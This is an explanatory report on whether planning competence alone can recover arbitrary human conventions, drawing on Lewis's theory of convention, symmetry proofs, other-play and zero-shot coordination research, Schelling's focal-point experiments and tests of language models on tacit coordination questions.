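# Whether arbitrary human conventions can be inferred by planning competence alone

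## What conventions are, and what is meant by planning alone

A convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem. People follow it because they expect others to, although a different regularity would also have worked. Examples include the side of the road people drive on and the sound they use for "dog". Philosophers and game theorists have long asked how a group settles on one regularity rather than another. AI researchers also ask whether a machine that plans very well and shares its human partner's goal could work out people's conventions by reasoning alone, or whether it would need data about people.

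A dropped telephone call contains most of the difficulty. Two people are talking and the line goes dead. Both want to go on. If both ring back, each gets a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody rings. The call resumes only if exactly one of them rings while the other waits. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), took the case from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. Suppose A and B each score 1 if the call resumes and 0 if it does not (A's score comes first in each cell):

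| | B rings back | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A rings back | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination game. Two of its cells are equilibria, meaning that neither party could have done better by acting differently alone, and the two are equally good. If A thinks B will ring with probability p, waiting earns A an average of p and ringing earns 1 − p, so A should wait if p is above one half and ring if it is below. A can use the table to work out the best reply to any belief about B, but not to work out which belief to hold.

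A can try to decide whether to ring or wait by reasoning about what B is thinking. B will ring if B expects A to wait, so A needs to know what B expects, which depends on what B thinks A expects, and so on. Lewis found that if A has an expectation about either person's action at any level of this regress, A can reason down from it to a decision, provided each knows the other's preferences and trusts the other's rationality. But A must get that expectation from somewhere other than the regress, because adding levels of reasoning without one only restates the problem.

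Lewis proved that in any finite two-person game where the players' payoffs always coincide and there is only one equilibrium, at least one action is never the best reply to anything the partner might do. Removing that action leaves a smaller game with the same property, so repeating the step leaves each player with one action. Planning alone is enough in these games, provided each player trusts the other to eliminate actions in the same way, but it may not be enough when there is more than one equilibrium.

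In Oberlin, the original caller called back and the other person waited. New residents learned the rule from others or from experience, and it lasted about a decade, until the cutoff ended. Lewis does not say whether any newcomer guessed it.

### Lewis's account and two rivals

Lewis generalised from cases like this one. People repeatedly face the same sort of coordination problem. They first solve it by luck, by choosing an option that stands out (a focal point), or by agreement, which is not required. Once a solution has worked, each person expects the others to repeat it and so has a reason to repeat it too. Each repetition strengthens that expectation.

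The definition he arrived at, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, has five clauses. A regularity R is a convention in a population facing a recurrent situation if and only if the following hold, and it is common knowledge that they hold (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

1. Every member of the population conforms to R.
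2. Each member expects the others to do the same.
3. The members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that everyone conform to some other regularity, incompatible with R, provided that at least all but one did.

Lewis later relaxed this to allow occasional exceptions. The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary, but it doesn't require the alternative to be equally good. American cars have the steering wheel on the left, and the highway patrol punishes people who drive on the wrong side. Both facts favour driving on the right. Even so, an American who expected everyone else to keep left would keep left too, and for Lewis that is enough to make driving on the right a convention.

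A precedent can be followed in more than one way, as Lewis also illustrated with the telephone. Yesterday A called B, the line dropped, and A rang back. Today B calls A and the line drops again. Doing the same as yesterday could mean that A rings back, or that the original caller, now B, does. Better planning would not help them choose between these readings. A record of several dropped calls in which the roles varied would help.

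*Convention for One Thought (2026)* describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, and extends it to a person coordinating with their future self. Lewis's account has had many critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Gilbert objected that a convention can survive when few people follow it. A social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though hardly anyone still sends them. She holds that a convention is a principle that the members of a group jointly accept, so that they hold one another to it, and Lewis's definition includes no such "ought". Gilbert wrote in 2008 that her account is not a variant of Lewis's, but that the two are compatible and both worth having. If she is right about the thank-you notes, an agent that recorded only what people do would miss part of what they expect of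 each other.

Ruth Millikan's disagreement is more fundamental. For her, a convention is a pattern that a population reproduces largely because of precedent, whether or not anyone has reasoned about it. People also learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water, but they keep doing it because it works, so it is not a convention. A convention in her sense is unlikely to appear independently in two populations. Her definition nearly settles the question about planning, since a pattern that any good planner would find unaided would hardly count as a convention. Lewis's definition leaves the question more open, because it separates the fact that people benefit from conforming if others do, which a planner can work out, from the question of which regularity the others follow.

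### Three sorts of rule that share the name

In ordinary speech "convention" covers rules of quite different sorts, and a planner's prospects vary with the sort.

Some rules have a functional reason, meaning that the facts of the problem make them better than any alternative. A newcomer who understood those facts would adopt the rules without being told. The jar in hot water is one example, and another is the rule that drivers coming towards each other should keep to separate lanes. Lewis gives the limiting case that no human language relies on ultrasonic whistles, which is not a convention because no humanly possible language could rely on them. Rules with a functional reason are often called conventions, but they don't meet the definition because no alternative would have worked.

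Other rules are partly constrained by facts that exclude most options, or favor some over others, but still leave more than one that would work. Lewis observes, for example, that bulky or perishable goods make poor currencies, and that goods that would keep some use if the currency collapsed make better ones, but many goods could still serve. The Oberlin rule is also partly constrained, despite its reputation as a textbook case of arbitrariness. The person who placed the call may still remember the number and must at least know where to find it. Lewis thought that rival rules (the called party rings back, or the older of the two, or the one whose name comes first in the alphabet) would have done "almost as well". A clever newcomer therefore had some grounds for guessing the actual rule, but not for much confidence, because a town that had settled on the older party would have had little reason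 to change. On a mobile phone, either party can return the call with one button, so the original caller's advantage has mostly gone.

Other rules are entirely arbitrary, because nothing about the problem favours the actual rule over its rival. W. V. Quine remarked in his foreword to Lewis's book that the syllable "big" could have meant "small" for all anyone cares. Lewis's example is the signal to Paul Revere, one lantern in the belfry if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. The reverse code would have warned him just as well. A planner who knew everything about troops, boats and lanterns but had never heard of the arrangement would have an even chance of reading a single lantern correctly.

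These categories differ in degree more than in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several writers who treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, including Cailin O'Connor, who measures it by how likely a given solution was to emerge. *ConventionPlay (2026)*, a paper on training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, notes that some conventions bring the partners a much higher joint return than others. Where they do, a planner can at least discount the bad ones. A single practice can also combine several sorts of rule. Oncoming cars keep to separate lanes for a functional reason, but the choice between left and right is almost arbitrary. Someone who reports that an agent "inferred the convention" may mean only that it inferred the functional part.

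### What the agent knows and what it may lack

In this report, planning competence is the ability to find the best actions given the rules of a situation, the goal and beliefs about others, without data on how the particular people involved behave. The agent considered here knows the rules, shares the person's goal and plans without error.

Each of these assumptions removes an uninteresting reason for failure. Because the agent knows the rules, it doesn't have to infer what the philosopher Andrei Marmor calls constitutive conventions, such as the rules of chess, which define an activity and which nobody expects an agent to deduce. Sharing the goal removes bargaining, which can arise in a variant of the telephone game that the Stanford entry calls Telephone Tag. In that variant the caller pays for the call, so calling is worth 1 and being called is worth 2. Each party would then prefer the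 other to call and may wait as a tactic. Planning without error rules out weak calculation as a cause of failure. The agent may still not know how these people break ties.

It could try to fill that gap in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three answers to the question of how players who cannot talk beforehand might converge on one equilibrium: by rational reflection on the structure of the problem, by psychological factors outside purely rational analysis, or by learning from experience. Its verdict is that reflection on structure fails even in the simplest case, where two people want to meet for dinner at either of two equally good restaurants. Breaking the tie takes some further input from psychology or experience. (For options that are perfectly symmetric, this is a matter of proof.)

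Much of the disagreement about what a very capable agent could infer comes from confusing different meanings of "planning alone", and both sides can be right about the question they are answering. Some people imagine an agent that has only the payoff table, and they correctly say that no amount of intelligence will tell it who calls back when a phone call is cut off. Others imagine an agent that knows a great deal about people, such as that they tend to finish what they started, notice whatever is unique, and prefer rules that are easy to teach. That agent might well guess that the original caller calls back in Oberlin, but it would be reasoning from evidence about people, even if none of that evidence came from Oberlin.

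We might say an agent "worked out" a convention whether it knew nothing about people, knew about people in general, or had records of the specific people it was dealing with. So each time an agent gets a convention right, it matters which of these was true.

### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

It is possible to build something close to an agent that knows nothing about people, usually through self-play, in which an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself as partners. Self-play needs no human data and can produce very strong players. In cooperative tasks, though, according to *Expected Return Symmetries (2025)*, it often ends in "arbitrary conventions that only work among agents trained together".

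*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein et al., 2021) illustrates this with robots that meet head-on and must swerve. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from the same run always pass each other safely, while robots from different runs crash half the time. The problem does not arise in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, at least against an optimal opponent, because all optimal strategies in such games are interchangeable. Strength at chess is therefore poor evidence that an agent could coordinate with a partner.

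Cross-play means testing an agent with partners that trained separately. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu and colleagues paired the models of each training method with one another in a grid. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the average of all the other cells is the cross-play score. The swerving robots would pass safely in 100% of self-play encounters and, on average over many runs, in 50% of cross-play ones. A gap like that shows that there was an arbitrary choice somewhere in the training, but Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* that the drop in score doesn't show what the convention was or where the agents used it.

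AI researchers also use the word more loosely than Lewis did. *ConventionPlay* roughly defines a convention as any feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. Two robots that both swerve right have a convention in this sense even if neither represents any expectation about the other. The difference hardly matters to a newcomer who has to join them, because the newcomer still has to find out which way they swerve.

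Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner at first meeting, without prior agreement or practice together. Hu and colleagues made it a research problem by asking for a training method whose programs, trained separately and without communication or data on particular partners' behaviour, do well when paired with each other, a test called cross-play. That is very nearly the question of what planning alone can achieve, except that the partners in these tests are usually other programs built on the same assumptions. Hu and colleagues called cross-play "a cheap proxy" for a method's potential with human players. It can be no more than a proxy, because programs that reason alike might agree with each other perfectly and all keep left in a country where people keep right. People also bring rules they learned from other people. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, as Fukushima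 and Puphal note, a community of competitive players publishes its convention system and teaches it to newcomers.

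## Two options that differ only in name

Two people sit in separate rooms, each facing the same two buttons. They win a point if they both press the same button, whichever it is, and nothing otherwise. The buttons look alike, and the two people have never met. Reasoning cannot get them to match more than half the time, and this is the strongest argument that planning alone cannot supply a convention.

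### Why no planner can beat chance

Suppose there are n options instead of two. Each person has some method, however clever, for turning a description of the problem into a choice. The proof has three steps.

1. The description lists n options and the rule that matching pays a point. Swapping the names of any two options gives back exactly the same description. (A relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged is called a symmetry.)
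2. A method that works from the description alone has no grounds for favouring one option over another, so it picks each with probability 1/n.
3. The two people choose independently. Both land on any given option with probability 1/n × 1/n, and there are n options, so they match with probability 1/n.

Pressing whichever button I notice first doesn't get around step 2, because my partner may notice the other one first. If my partner's names for the n options are in random order relative to mine, my partner's choice matches mine with probability 1/n, whatever I choose. The proof therefore assumes that the two people share no labels. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* states this assumption precisely. Each designer trains agents on a randomly relabelled copy of the problem, and the agents then play together in the original. Giving both designers the same program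 doesn't help, because "press button 1" can refer to different buttons in different copies. A coin toss that both people can see doesn't help either, because they would still have to agree on which button heads stands for.

Outside such puzzles, options nearly always have labels. One button is on the left, and both people may know it. The limit of 1/n no longer holds, because "both press left" is a plan they can both follow. But the payoffs are still the same for left and right, so each person needs some reason to think the other will go by position and prefer that side. Labels also have to look the same to both people. Alphabetical order would put "cat" before "dog", but *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a German reader would put *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat).

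Symmetry between people causes the same problem as symmetry between options. In the dropped telephone call, if nothing distinguishes A from B, any reasoning that leads A to ring back with probability x leads B to do the same. The probability that exactly one of them rings is then 2x(1 − x), which is never more than one half. The Oberlin rule worked because "original caller" applies to only one of them. Identifying what is interchangeable can be harder than these examples suggest. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) found that a simple test is enough for two-player matching games, but that in general the symmetries among options cannot be determined separately from those among players.

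### The lever that pays less

Most problems are not perfectly symmetric, and a good planner can exploit any asymmetry. Hu and colleagues illustrated this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. If every lever pays 1, they average 0.1. If one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine pay 1, two people who go for the higher prize must choose among nine interchangeable levers, so they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 every time. That lever is the best choice because its prize makes it unique, and it would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.12.

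This depends slightly on the partner reasoning in the same way. Suppose the partner pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise picks at random among the nine. Pulling the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9q on average, and pulling one of the others earns (1 − q)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better whenever q is above about 0.11. Agents trained by self-play fall below that threshold, because they can get 1 with their training partners and so never settle on the 0.9 lever. Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent trained to do well with a population of such partners would choose at random among the nine. So even in this game, the right choice depends on a belief about whether the partner also planned for playing with strangers.

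Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called other-play. Write π₁ and π₂ for the two players' strategies and J(π₁, π₂) for the average score when they play together. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest score:

maximise J(π₁, π₂)

Other-play scores the first player against randomly relabelled versions of the second:

maximise E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here φ is a symmetry chosen uniformly at random from Φ, the set of all the problem's symmetries. E_φ is the average over those choices, and φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after the relabelling. If both agents plan to pull lever 3, one of the nine, they score 1 under self-play but 1/9 under other-play, because the relabelling sends the partner to each of the nine equally often. If both plan to pull the 0.9 lever, they score 0.9 under either. In practice, the designer gives each agent its own random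 relabelling in every training game so that it cannot learn to rely on names.

Hu and colleagues ran both methods 30 times on the lever game. The self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed to coordinate with self-play agents from other runs, while the other-play agents scored 0.9 in both settings. Other-play also raised scores between separately trained agents in Hanabi, where the colours of the cards are interchangeable. The designer has to supply the symmetries, because other-play doesn't discover them.

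### Cat and Dog

The lever game shows what a planner should do when one option stands out. In the Cat and Dog game, the planner can instead accept a lower reward to avoid needing a convention. Hayler and colleagues used this game to test language models, which often relied on a convention anyway.

Alice can see whether there is a cat or a dog on her side of a wall. Bob, on the other side, can't. Both receive the same score. Alice moves first and has four choices:

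- End the game for 1 point.
- Remove the wall, which costs 5 points but lets Bob see the animal.
- Switch on a light on Bob's side, for free.
- Leave the light off, also for free.

If the game is still going, Bob can take half a point and stop, or he can name the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

If Alice and Bob had agreed beforehand that light on means "cat", they would score 10 every time. The opposite code would be just as good. Without an agreement, Alice can remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal and name it, which gives them −5 + 10 = 5.

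Suppose instead that she signals and that Bob always guesses. Let p be the probability that he reads the signal as she intended. Their average score is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This beats the safe 5 only if p is above 0.75. For two strangers with no shared labels, p is one half, so signalling is worth nothing on average, which is less than Alice could get by ending the game. Once Bob has seen the light, he should guess rather than take the half point whenever his confidence in his reading is above 0.525, a much lower threshold than Alice's. Bob will therefore act on a slight hunch about the code, and Alice has to allow for that.

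Without the convention, they therefore lose half of the attainable score, and more planning cannot recover it. But the threshold also shows that even imperfect knowledge of people could help. If Alice had reason to think that four people in five would take a light to mean "cat", signalling would score 6 on average.

Some signalling codes are not arbitrary. In a related game, Tiny Hanabi, each player holds one of two cards, and the first player's move can tell the second which card the first has. In the original version, only one code earns the maximum of 10 on every deal, because the reverse code scores nothing on one of them. Two planners who have never met could each work out which code to use. Hayler and colleagues changed the payoffs so that both codes earn 10. The players then face the same problem as Alice and Bob, with a safe alternative worth 8.

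### What repetition adds

Strangers who play the same coordination game repeatedly can use what happened in earlier rounds. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) works out optimal play for people who want the same thing and cannot talk, but can see each other's past choices. They start with no shared labels for the options, and their moves soon create some, such as "the button we both pressed".

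With two buttons, each person presses one at random until they match. They match with probability one half in each round, so it takes two rounds on average. A mismatch doesn't help them, even though it distinguishes the buttons as "the one I pressed" and "the one you pressed", because they miss again if both stay put or both switch. Exactly one of them has to switch, which is the telephone problem again. No number of rounds guarantees a match, but the chance that they haven't matched after ten is less than one in a thousand.

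Three buttons are easier than two, even though the chance of matching in the first round is only one in three. If the players miss, they have pressed two different buttons, and the one left untouched stands out to both of them. They both press it in the second round and are certain to match. The average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2, or about 1.7 rounds. With four buttons, a miss leaves two pressed and two untouched, so no single button stands out, and the average rises to 2.5 rounds.

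Once two people have matched, they can use the match as a precedent and press the same button again. Haller and Crawford found that a useful precedent can be worth an initial loss. In some of their examples, players sometimes begin with an option that is worse whatever the partner does, because it helps them coordinate later.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, later worked out how to match as soon as possible with any number of identical options. They showed that a single procedure is best in every case except four options. With four buttons, after a miss, the players can choose between the two they have pressed or between the two they haven't, and both plans give an even chance of matching. They also showed that no other two-player game of the same size, in which each round either succeeds or fails, takes longer on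 average under the best play.

A planner with no data about people can come to share a convention with a stranger if the two can practise together. But it can't know which convention an established community uses when it first joins.

### Does a precedent settle anything?

The economists Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, doubted even the claim about practice. Suppose two people have just matched on the left button. They could both keep pressing left, or both switch to the right and keep alternating. Either plan matches every time, so neither is better. But if one person repeats while the other alternates, they miss in the next round.

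That mistake can make them match less often. Suppose that after a match A always repeats and B always switches, and that after a miss both choose at random. Every match is then followed by a miss, so they match in only a third of all rounds, which is less often than if they had chosen at random every time. They could each notice the problem and adapt, but then they would have to work out which of them should change.

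Goyal and Janssen argue that Haller and Crawford assumed more than individual rationality. A rational player who wants the team to succeed can look for the best joint plan and do his part in it. If there is exactly one best plan, both players find it. If there are several, each may do his part in a different one, and the only way to rule that out is to assume that they choose a plan together. According to Goyal and Janssen, this replaces the problem of which button to press with the problem of which plan to follow, and the players now need a convention for choosing plans. If the players share labels from the start, Haller and Crawford's assumption implies that they match in the first round, even though "both press left" and "both press right" are equally good.

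Goyal and Janssen concede that planning alone is enough when there are three buttons without shared labels. After the players match, the two remaining buttons are interchangeable, so "switch" doesn't specify which one to press, and repeating is the only plan certain to work. With two buttons, "switch" does specify a single button, so it ties with repeating. They report the same kind of tie with four buttons and with six or more.

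They also question what it means to do the same thing again, using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose one player calls the buttons TOP and BOTTOM. The other uses TOTTOM to mean the top button until noon and the bottom one afterwards, and BOP to mean the reverse. The players match on the top button just before noon, and both decide to repeat what worked. After noon they press different buttons, and each accuses the other of having changed. The example seems silly because nobody talks like this, but that is a fact about people, and someone who relies on it is relying on more than the payoffs. The two ways of repeating yesterday's telephone call are a more ordinary case of the same difficulty.

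A player cannot always solve this problem by learning from the partner's behaviour. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who update their beliefs correctly will eventually predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. Their own condition is weaker than this. Goyal and Janssen illustrate why the condition matters with an example in which B presses right every time. If A thought from the start that B might always press right, A grows more confident of this with each round and eventually presses right too. But if A was certain that B would switch to left at some point, and in every round thinks the switch more likely than not to come now, A will press left forever. There are far more possible strategies than anyone can give a positive probability to, so Goyal and Janssen conclude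 that the players need a shared sense of which ones are worth considering. In their view, some conventions must already exist before rational learning can explain the rest.

The argument is sound where there is a tie, but it doesn't show that an agent needs much information about people. "Repeat what worked" is a single rule that would work in a huge number of problems. An agent that knew people tend to follow it could build new conventions with them without learning each one from data.

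### Ties between equally good plans

The same weakness turned up in other-play about 25 years later. Hu and colleagues had argued that other-play was the best method two designers could agree on. They assumed in their proof that it would always find a single best strategy, but Treutlein and colleagues showed that it may not.

In Treutlein and colleagues' counterexample, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They score 1 if they match and −1 if they miss, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. Both have to start at random, and if they miss, they choose at random again. If they match, they can both repeat or both switch, and the two plans score equally under other-play. Either plan averages 0 in the first round and one half in the second, since half the time the players have matched and are certain to match again. But if one player repeats and the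 other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a miss in the second, and the second-round average falls to minus one half. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 agents with other-play, and both plans emerged about equally often. Pairs from different runs were therefore often incompatible, although nearly every agent was close to perfect by other-play's measure.

Adding a tie-breaker fixes this. Each designer trains several candidates, scores each with a fixed random formula that all the designers share, and keeps the one with the highest score. Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with such a tie-breaker is optimal when labels are not shared, and in their experiments it came close to the best possible score. They didn't regard this as a success, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary formula beforehand have a convention, and zero-shot coordination was meant to do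 without one.

Sometimes other-play fails in a way that no tie-breaker can fix. In another of their games, one of the two players has an extra task in the last round, which makes the players distinguishable. Other-play uses this difference to assign roles, so that if the players miss in the first round, one particular player moves to the other lever while the partner stays put. But having an extra task is no reason either to move or to stay. Treutlein and colleagues thought that two sensible strangers would both choose at random again, which other-play never learns to do because it scores lower. Planners can use an asymmetry to coordinate, but they may not be able to infer from it which player should take which role.

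They propose changing the problem's rules so that designers may share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. A preference for simple plans would probably count as an idea, and it would favour repeating over switching. But it would work only if the partner had the same preference and the same notion of what is simple.

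## Naming the same city without talking

Two people have to meet in New York on a given day, but neither knows where or at what time, and they cannot contact each other. Thousands of places would do equally well, so if both chose at random they would almost certainly miss each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) reported putting this problem to people in New Haven, Connecticut. More than half named the information booth at Grand Central station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

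The 1/n limit doesn't apply here, because everyone who says "Grand Central" means the same place. But the payoffs don't favour that place over any other.

### Where people converge

Schelling asked several more questions in which people won only by giving the same answer:

| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one square in a 4 × 4 grid | Upper left | 24 of 41 |
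| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |

Two people drawn at random from the 42 would match on heads or tails 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the grid they would match at least a third of the time, compared with one in sixteen by chance. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be luck, even though the sample was small and he called it unscientific.

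A planner could find a reason for some of these answers. The number 1 is easy to single out because it is the smallest positive whole number, and there is no largest. An option that is the only one of its kind also stands out. When a map showed one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones.

Often, though, several options are unique in some way. Forty-one people were asked to circle the same number as one another from the list 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555. All but four chose one of the first three, with 7 slightly ahead of 100. The number 7 is the smallest and comes first in the list, 100 is the roundest, and 13 is supposed to be unlucky, but the rules don't rank those distinctions.

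Facts that make no difference to the payoffs can also change people's answers. In another of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 owed a total of $25 in tax. Each wrote down a share without talking to the other, and if the shares fell short of $25, each had to pay the full amount. Of 16 people, 12 split the tax in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people split it equally. The payoffs hadn't changed, so an agent that looked only at payoffs would have had to give the same answer to both versions and would have been wrong about one of them.

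### Measuring agreement

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, took questions like these into controlled experiments with money at stake, and people again matched far more often than chance would predict. But a high matching rate doesn't reveal whether people were trying to match or simply have similar tastes. Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) separated the two by asking the same questions under three instructions:

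- **Pick:** choose an option, with no partner to think about.
- **Guess:** say what another participant would choose.
- **Coordinate:** choose the same option as a partner who is trying to do the same.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with about 50 participants, which used 14 questions in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues later gave the same questions to large language models.

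Both teams scored the answers with the coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from the group chose the same option. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Suppose ten people choose among five options, and seven choose the first, two the second and one the third. The index is (7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 44/90, or about 0.49. Multiplying this by the number of options gives the normalised index, here about 2.4. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement with five options scores 5.

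Two of the Nottingham questions show how much the instruction matters. One offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. The other offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, although every option paid the same number of points. Converting the human scores that Aharon and colleagues give into matching probabilities produces this table:

| Usual answer when coordinating | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
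|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Money | 29% | 72% | 87% |

Random choice would give 20%. People who were only picking barely beat that, so shared taste can't explain most of the agreement. (The "guess" column gives how often two guessers agreed with each other, which is different from how often they guessed right.)

### Three explanations

Cognitive hierarchy theory explains matching as a best reply to what less thoughtful people would do. Level-0 people pick whatever appeals to them. Level-1 people choose the option most likely to match a level-0 partner, and people at higher levels reply to a mixture of the levels below. Suppose that, given five places, 30% of level-0 people would choose Florida and the rest would divide equally among the other four. Two level-0 people would then match only 21% of the time, but two level-1 people would always match because both would say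 Florida.

Each higher level depends entirely on the preference that level 0 supplies. If pickers were spread evenly across the options, a level-1 player would have no reason to choose one over another, and neither would anyone above. Lewis's regress had the same gap. If the theory is right, a planner needs to know what people choose when nobody else is involved, and it could learn this from surveys of individual choices without ever watching people coordinate.

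On the second account, team reasoning, each person asks which rule would work best if both followed it and then does their own part, rather than starting by predicting the other. This gives planning a larger role. On a map with one house and many crossroads, a planner can reject "go to a crossroads" without any data, even if most people like crossroads, just as it would reject the nine interchangeable levers in the lever game. But "choose the smallest number" and "choose the roundest number" both succeed every time if both people follow them, so they tie. To choose between them, the planner must know which rule its partner would think of, or think of first.

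In Michael Bacharach's theory of variable frames, a frame is the set of descriptions that come to mind when someone considers the options, and people can follow a rule only if its terms are in their frame. Suppose two people are each trying to choose the same block as the other from ten wooden blocks, of which two are red and one of the others has an odd grain. Everyone notices the colour, but only a fraction v of people notice the grain, and those who don't will choose one of the red blocks at random. If everyone who notices the grain chooses the odd block, each of them matches with probability v. If they choose a red block instead, they match half the time. They should therefore choose the odd block only if v is above one half.

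A planner can do that calculation perfectly, but it can't get v from the rules, because v depends on people's eyesight, how long they look and whether they know anything about wood. A planner with sharper perception than its partner will notice many more distinctions, and it also has to work out which of them the partner missed.

The three instructions give some evidence about which account is right. Cognitive hierarchy predicts that people told to coordinate will mostly give the same answers as people told to guess. The Nottingham averages fit this fairly well, with a normalised index of 1.98 for guessing and 2.18 for coordinating. The Amsterdam averages, 1.27 and 1.85, fit less well because coordinating produced much more agreement. Aharon and colleagues used a language model to sort the Amsterdam answers, and found that people favoured extreme options when picking or guessing. When coordinating,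 they moved towards the one option that lacked a feature all the others had, which looks more like a search for a rule that both players could follow. People apparently use both methods, and which one they use varies with the questions or the group, so a planner would also need to know which method to expect.

### Whether the answer can be deduced

Schelling doubted that reasoning alone could solve these problems. He wrote that solving them "may depend on imagination more than on logic", and that poets might do better than logicians. He thought logic usually helps only after imagination has picked out a clue. What people find prominent also depends on the time, the place and who they are. People lost in a circular area may head for the centre, but only someone trained in mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Schelling acknowledged that his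 respondents may have chosen Grand Central because of where they lived, since New Haven's trains run there.

Later in the book he argued that even a theory that advises rational players what to do "cannot be based on purely formal analysis", because which hints people can take, and how well, are empirical questions about perception. His example was whether two sides could more easily keep a war limited in Southeast Asia, with familiar weapons, or on the moon, with strange ones. He thought nobody could answer confidently without evidence.

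Schelling thought rational players would use the incidental details of a situation, because those details help both sides and both sides know it. A player is planning badly if they treat Grand Central as one address among thousands because its fame doesn't affect the payoffs.

Schelling's own experiments support his doubts about deduction. In one question, people had to vote for whichever candidate would win a majority on the second ballot. He wrote a version in which Jones and Robinson had tied for the lead on the first ballot, expecting the tie to make agreement difficult. Despite his expertise in focal points, he failed to predict that 16 of 18 people would vote for Jones, apparently because his name came earlier in the list. After six experiments testing which options people notice in hide-and-seek games, Wolff (2017) similarly wrote that what participants find salient is "not obvious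 a priori".

The New Haven respondents had no records of one another's choices, but they had other evidence of how people choose. Each could consult their own first reaction, which is a sample of one from roughly the right population, and each had lived among other people for years. A planner that is not human has to get equivalent evidence from somewhere else. This does not mean it needs data about its particular partner, because nobody in these experiments had any.

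### The same questions put to language models

Language models could have learned such conventions from the enormous amount of human writing they are trained on. Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models. They asked each question 90 times, using three random orders of the options to detect any habit of choosing the first one.

Models from a single maker agreed with each other about as well as people did. Under the "coordinate" instruction in Nottingham, Meta's Llama models scored 2.50 on the normalised index and Alibaba's Qwen models 2.14, against 2.18 for people. When the researchers pooled seven models from three makers, the group did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse in Nottingham, where more of the answers depended on culture.

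People choosing among five times of the week overwhelmingly picked Saturday night when guessing or coordinating, while the models split between two options. On the question that included Florida, the models tended to choose whichever place was listed first. They most often chose chocolate from a list of five prizes, while people chose money. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who were guessing mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Any planner could derive that answer, but it would work only with a partner who also checks for primes.

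The researchers then told the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham, and asked them to choose what people from there would like. They used a similar prompt for Amsterdam. With this cultural prompt, the pooled models did as well as people or better in both cities. Nearly all the answers became Saturday night, with two answers matching about 95% of the time. The models must already have known about Saturday nights, since the prompt didn't mention them. It is less clear that the cultural part of the prompt caused the improvement, because the standard prompt had said that the partner was another language model, so the new one also changed whom the models were trying to match. Choosing the first option may have been a poor way to match another model, but it isn't evidence that the model couldn't have guessed what a person would say.

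The prompt didn't help with Florida. Another prompt, which recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, raised the score. The models then almost always chose Ontario, the only Canadian province in the list, and their normalised index was 2.86, almost the same as the human 2.88. But the popular answer among people was Florida, so a model would almost never have matched a person who gave it. On the prize question, the same prompt led the models to converge on winning nothing. The coordination index can't detect this kind of failure, because it measures only whether the members of a group agree with one another. Self-play scores have the same limitation.

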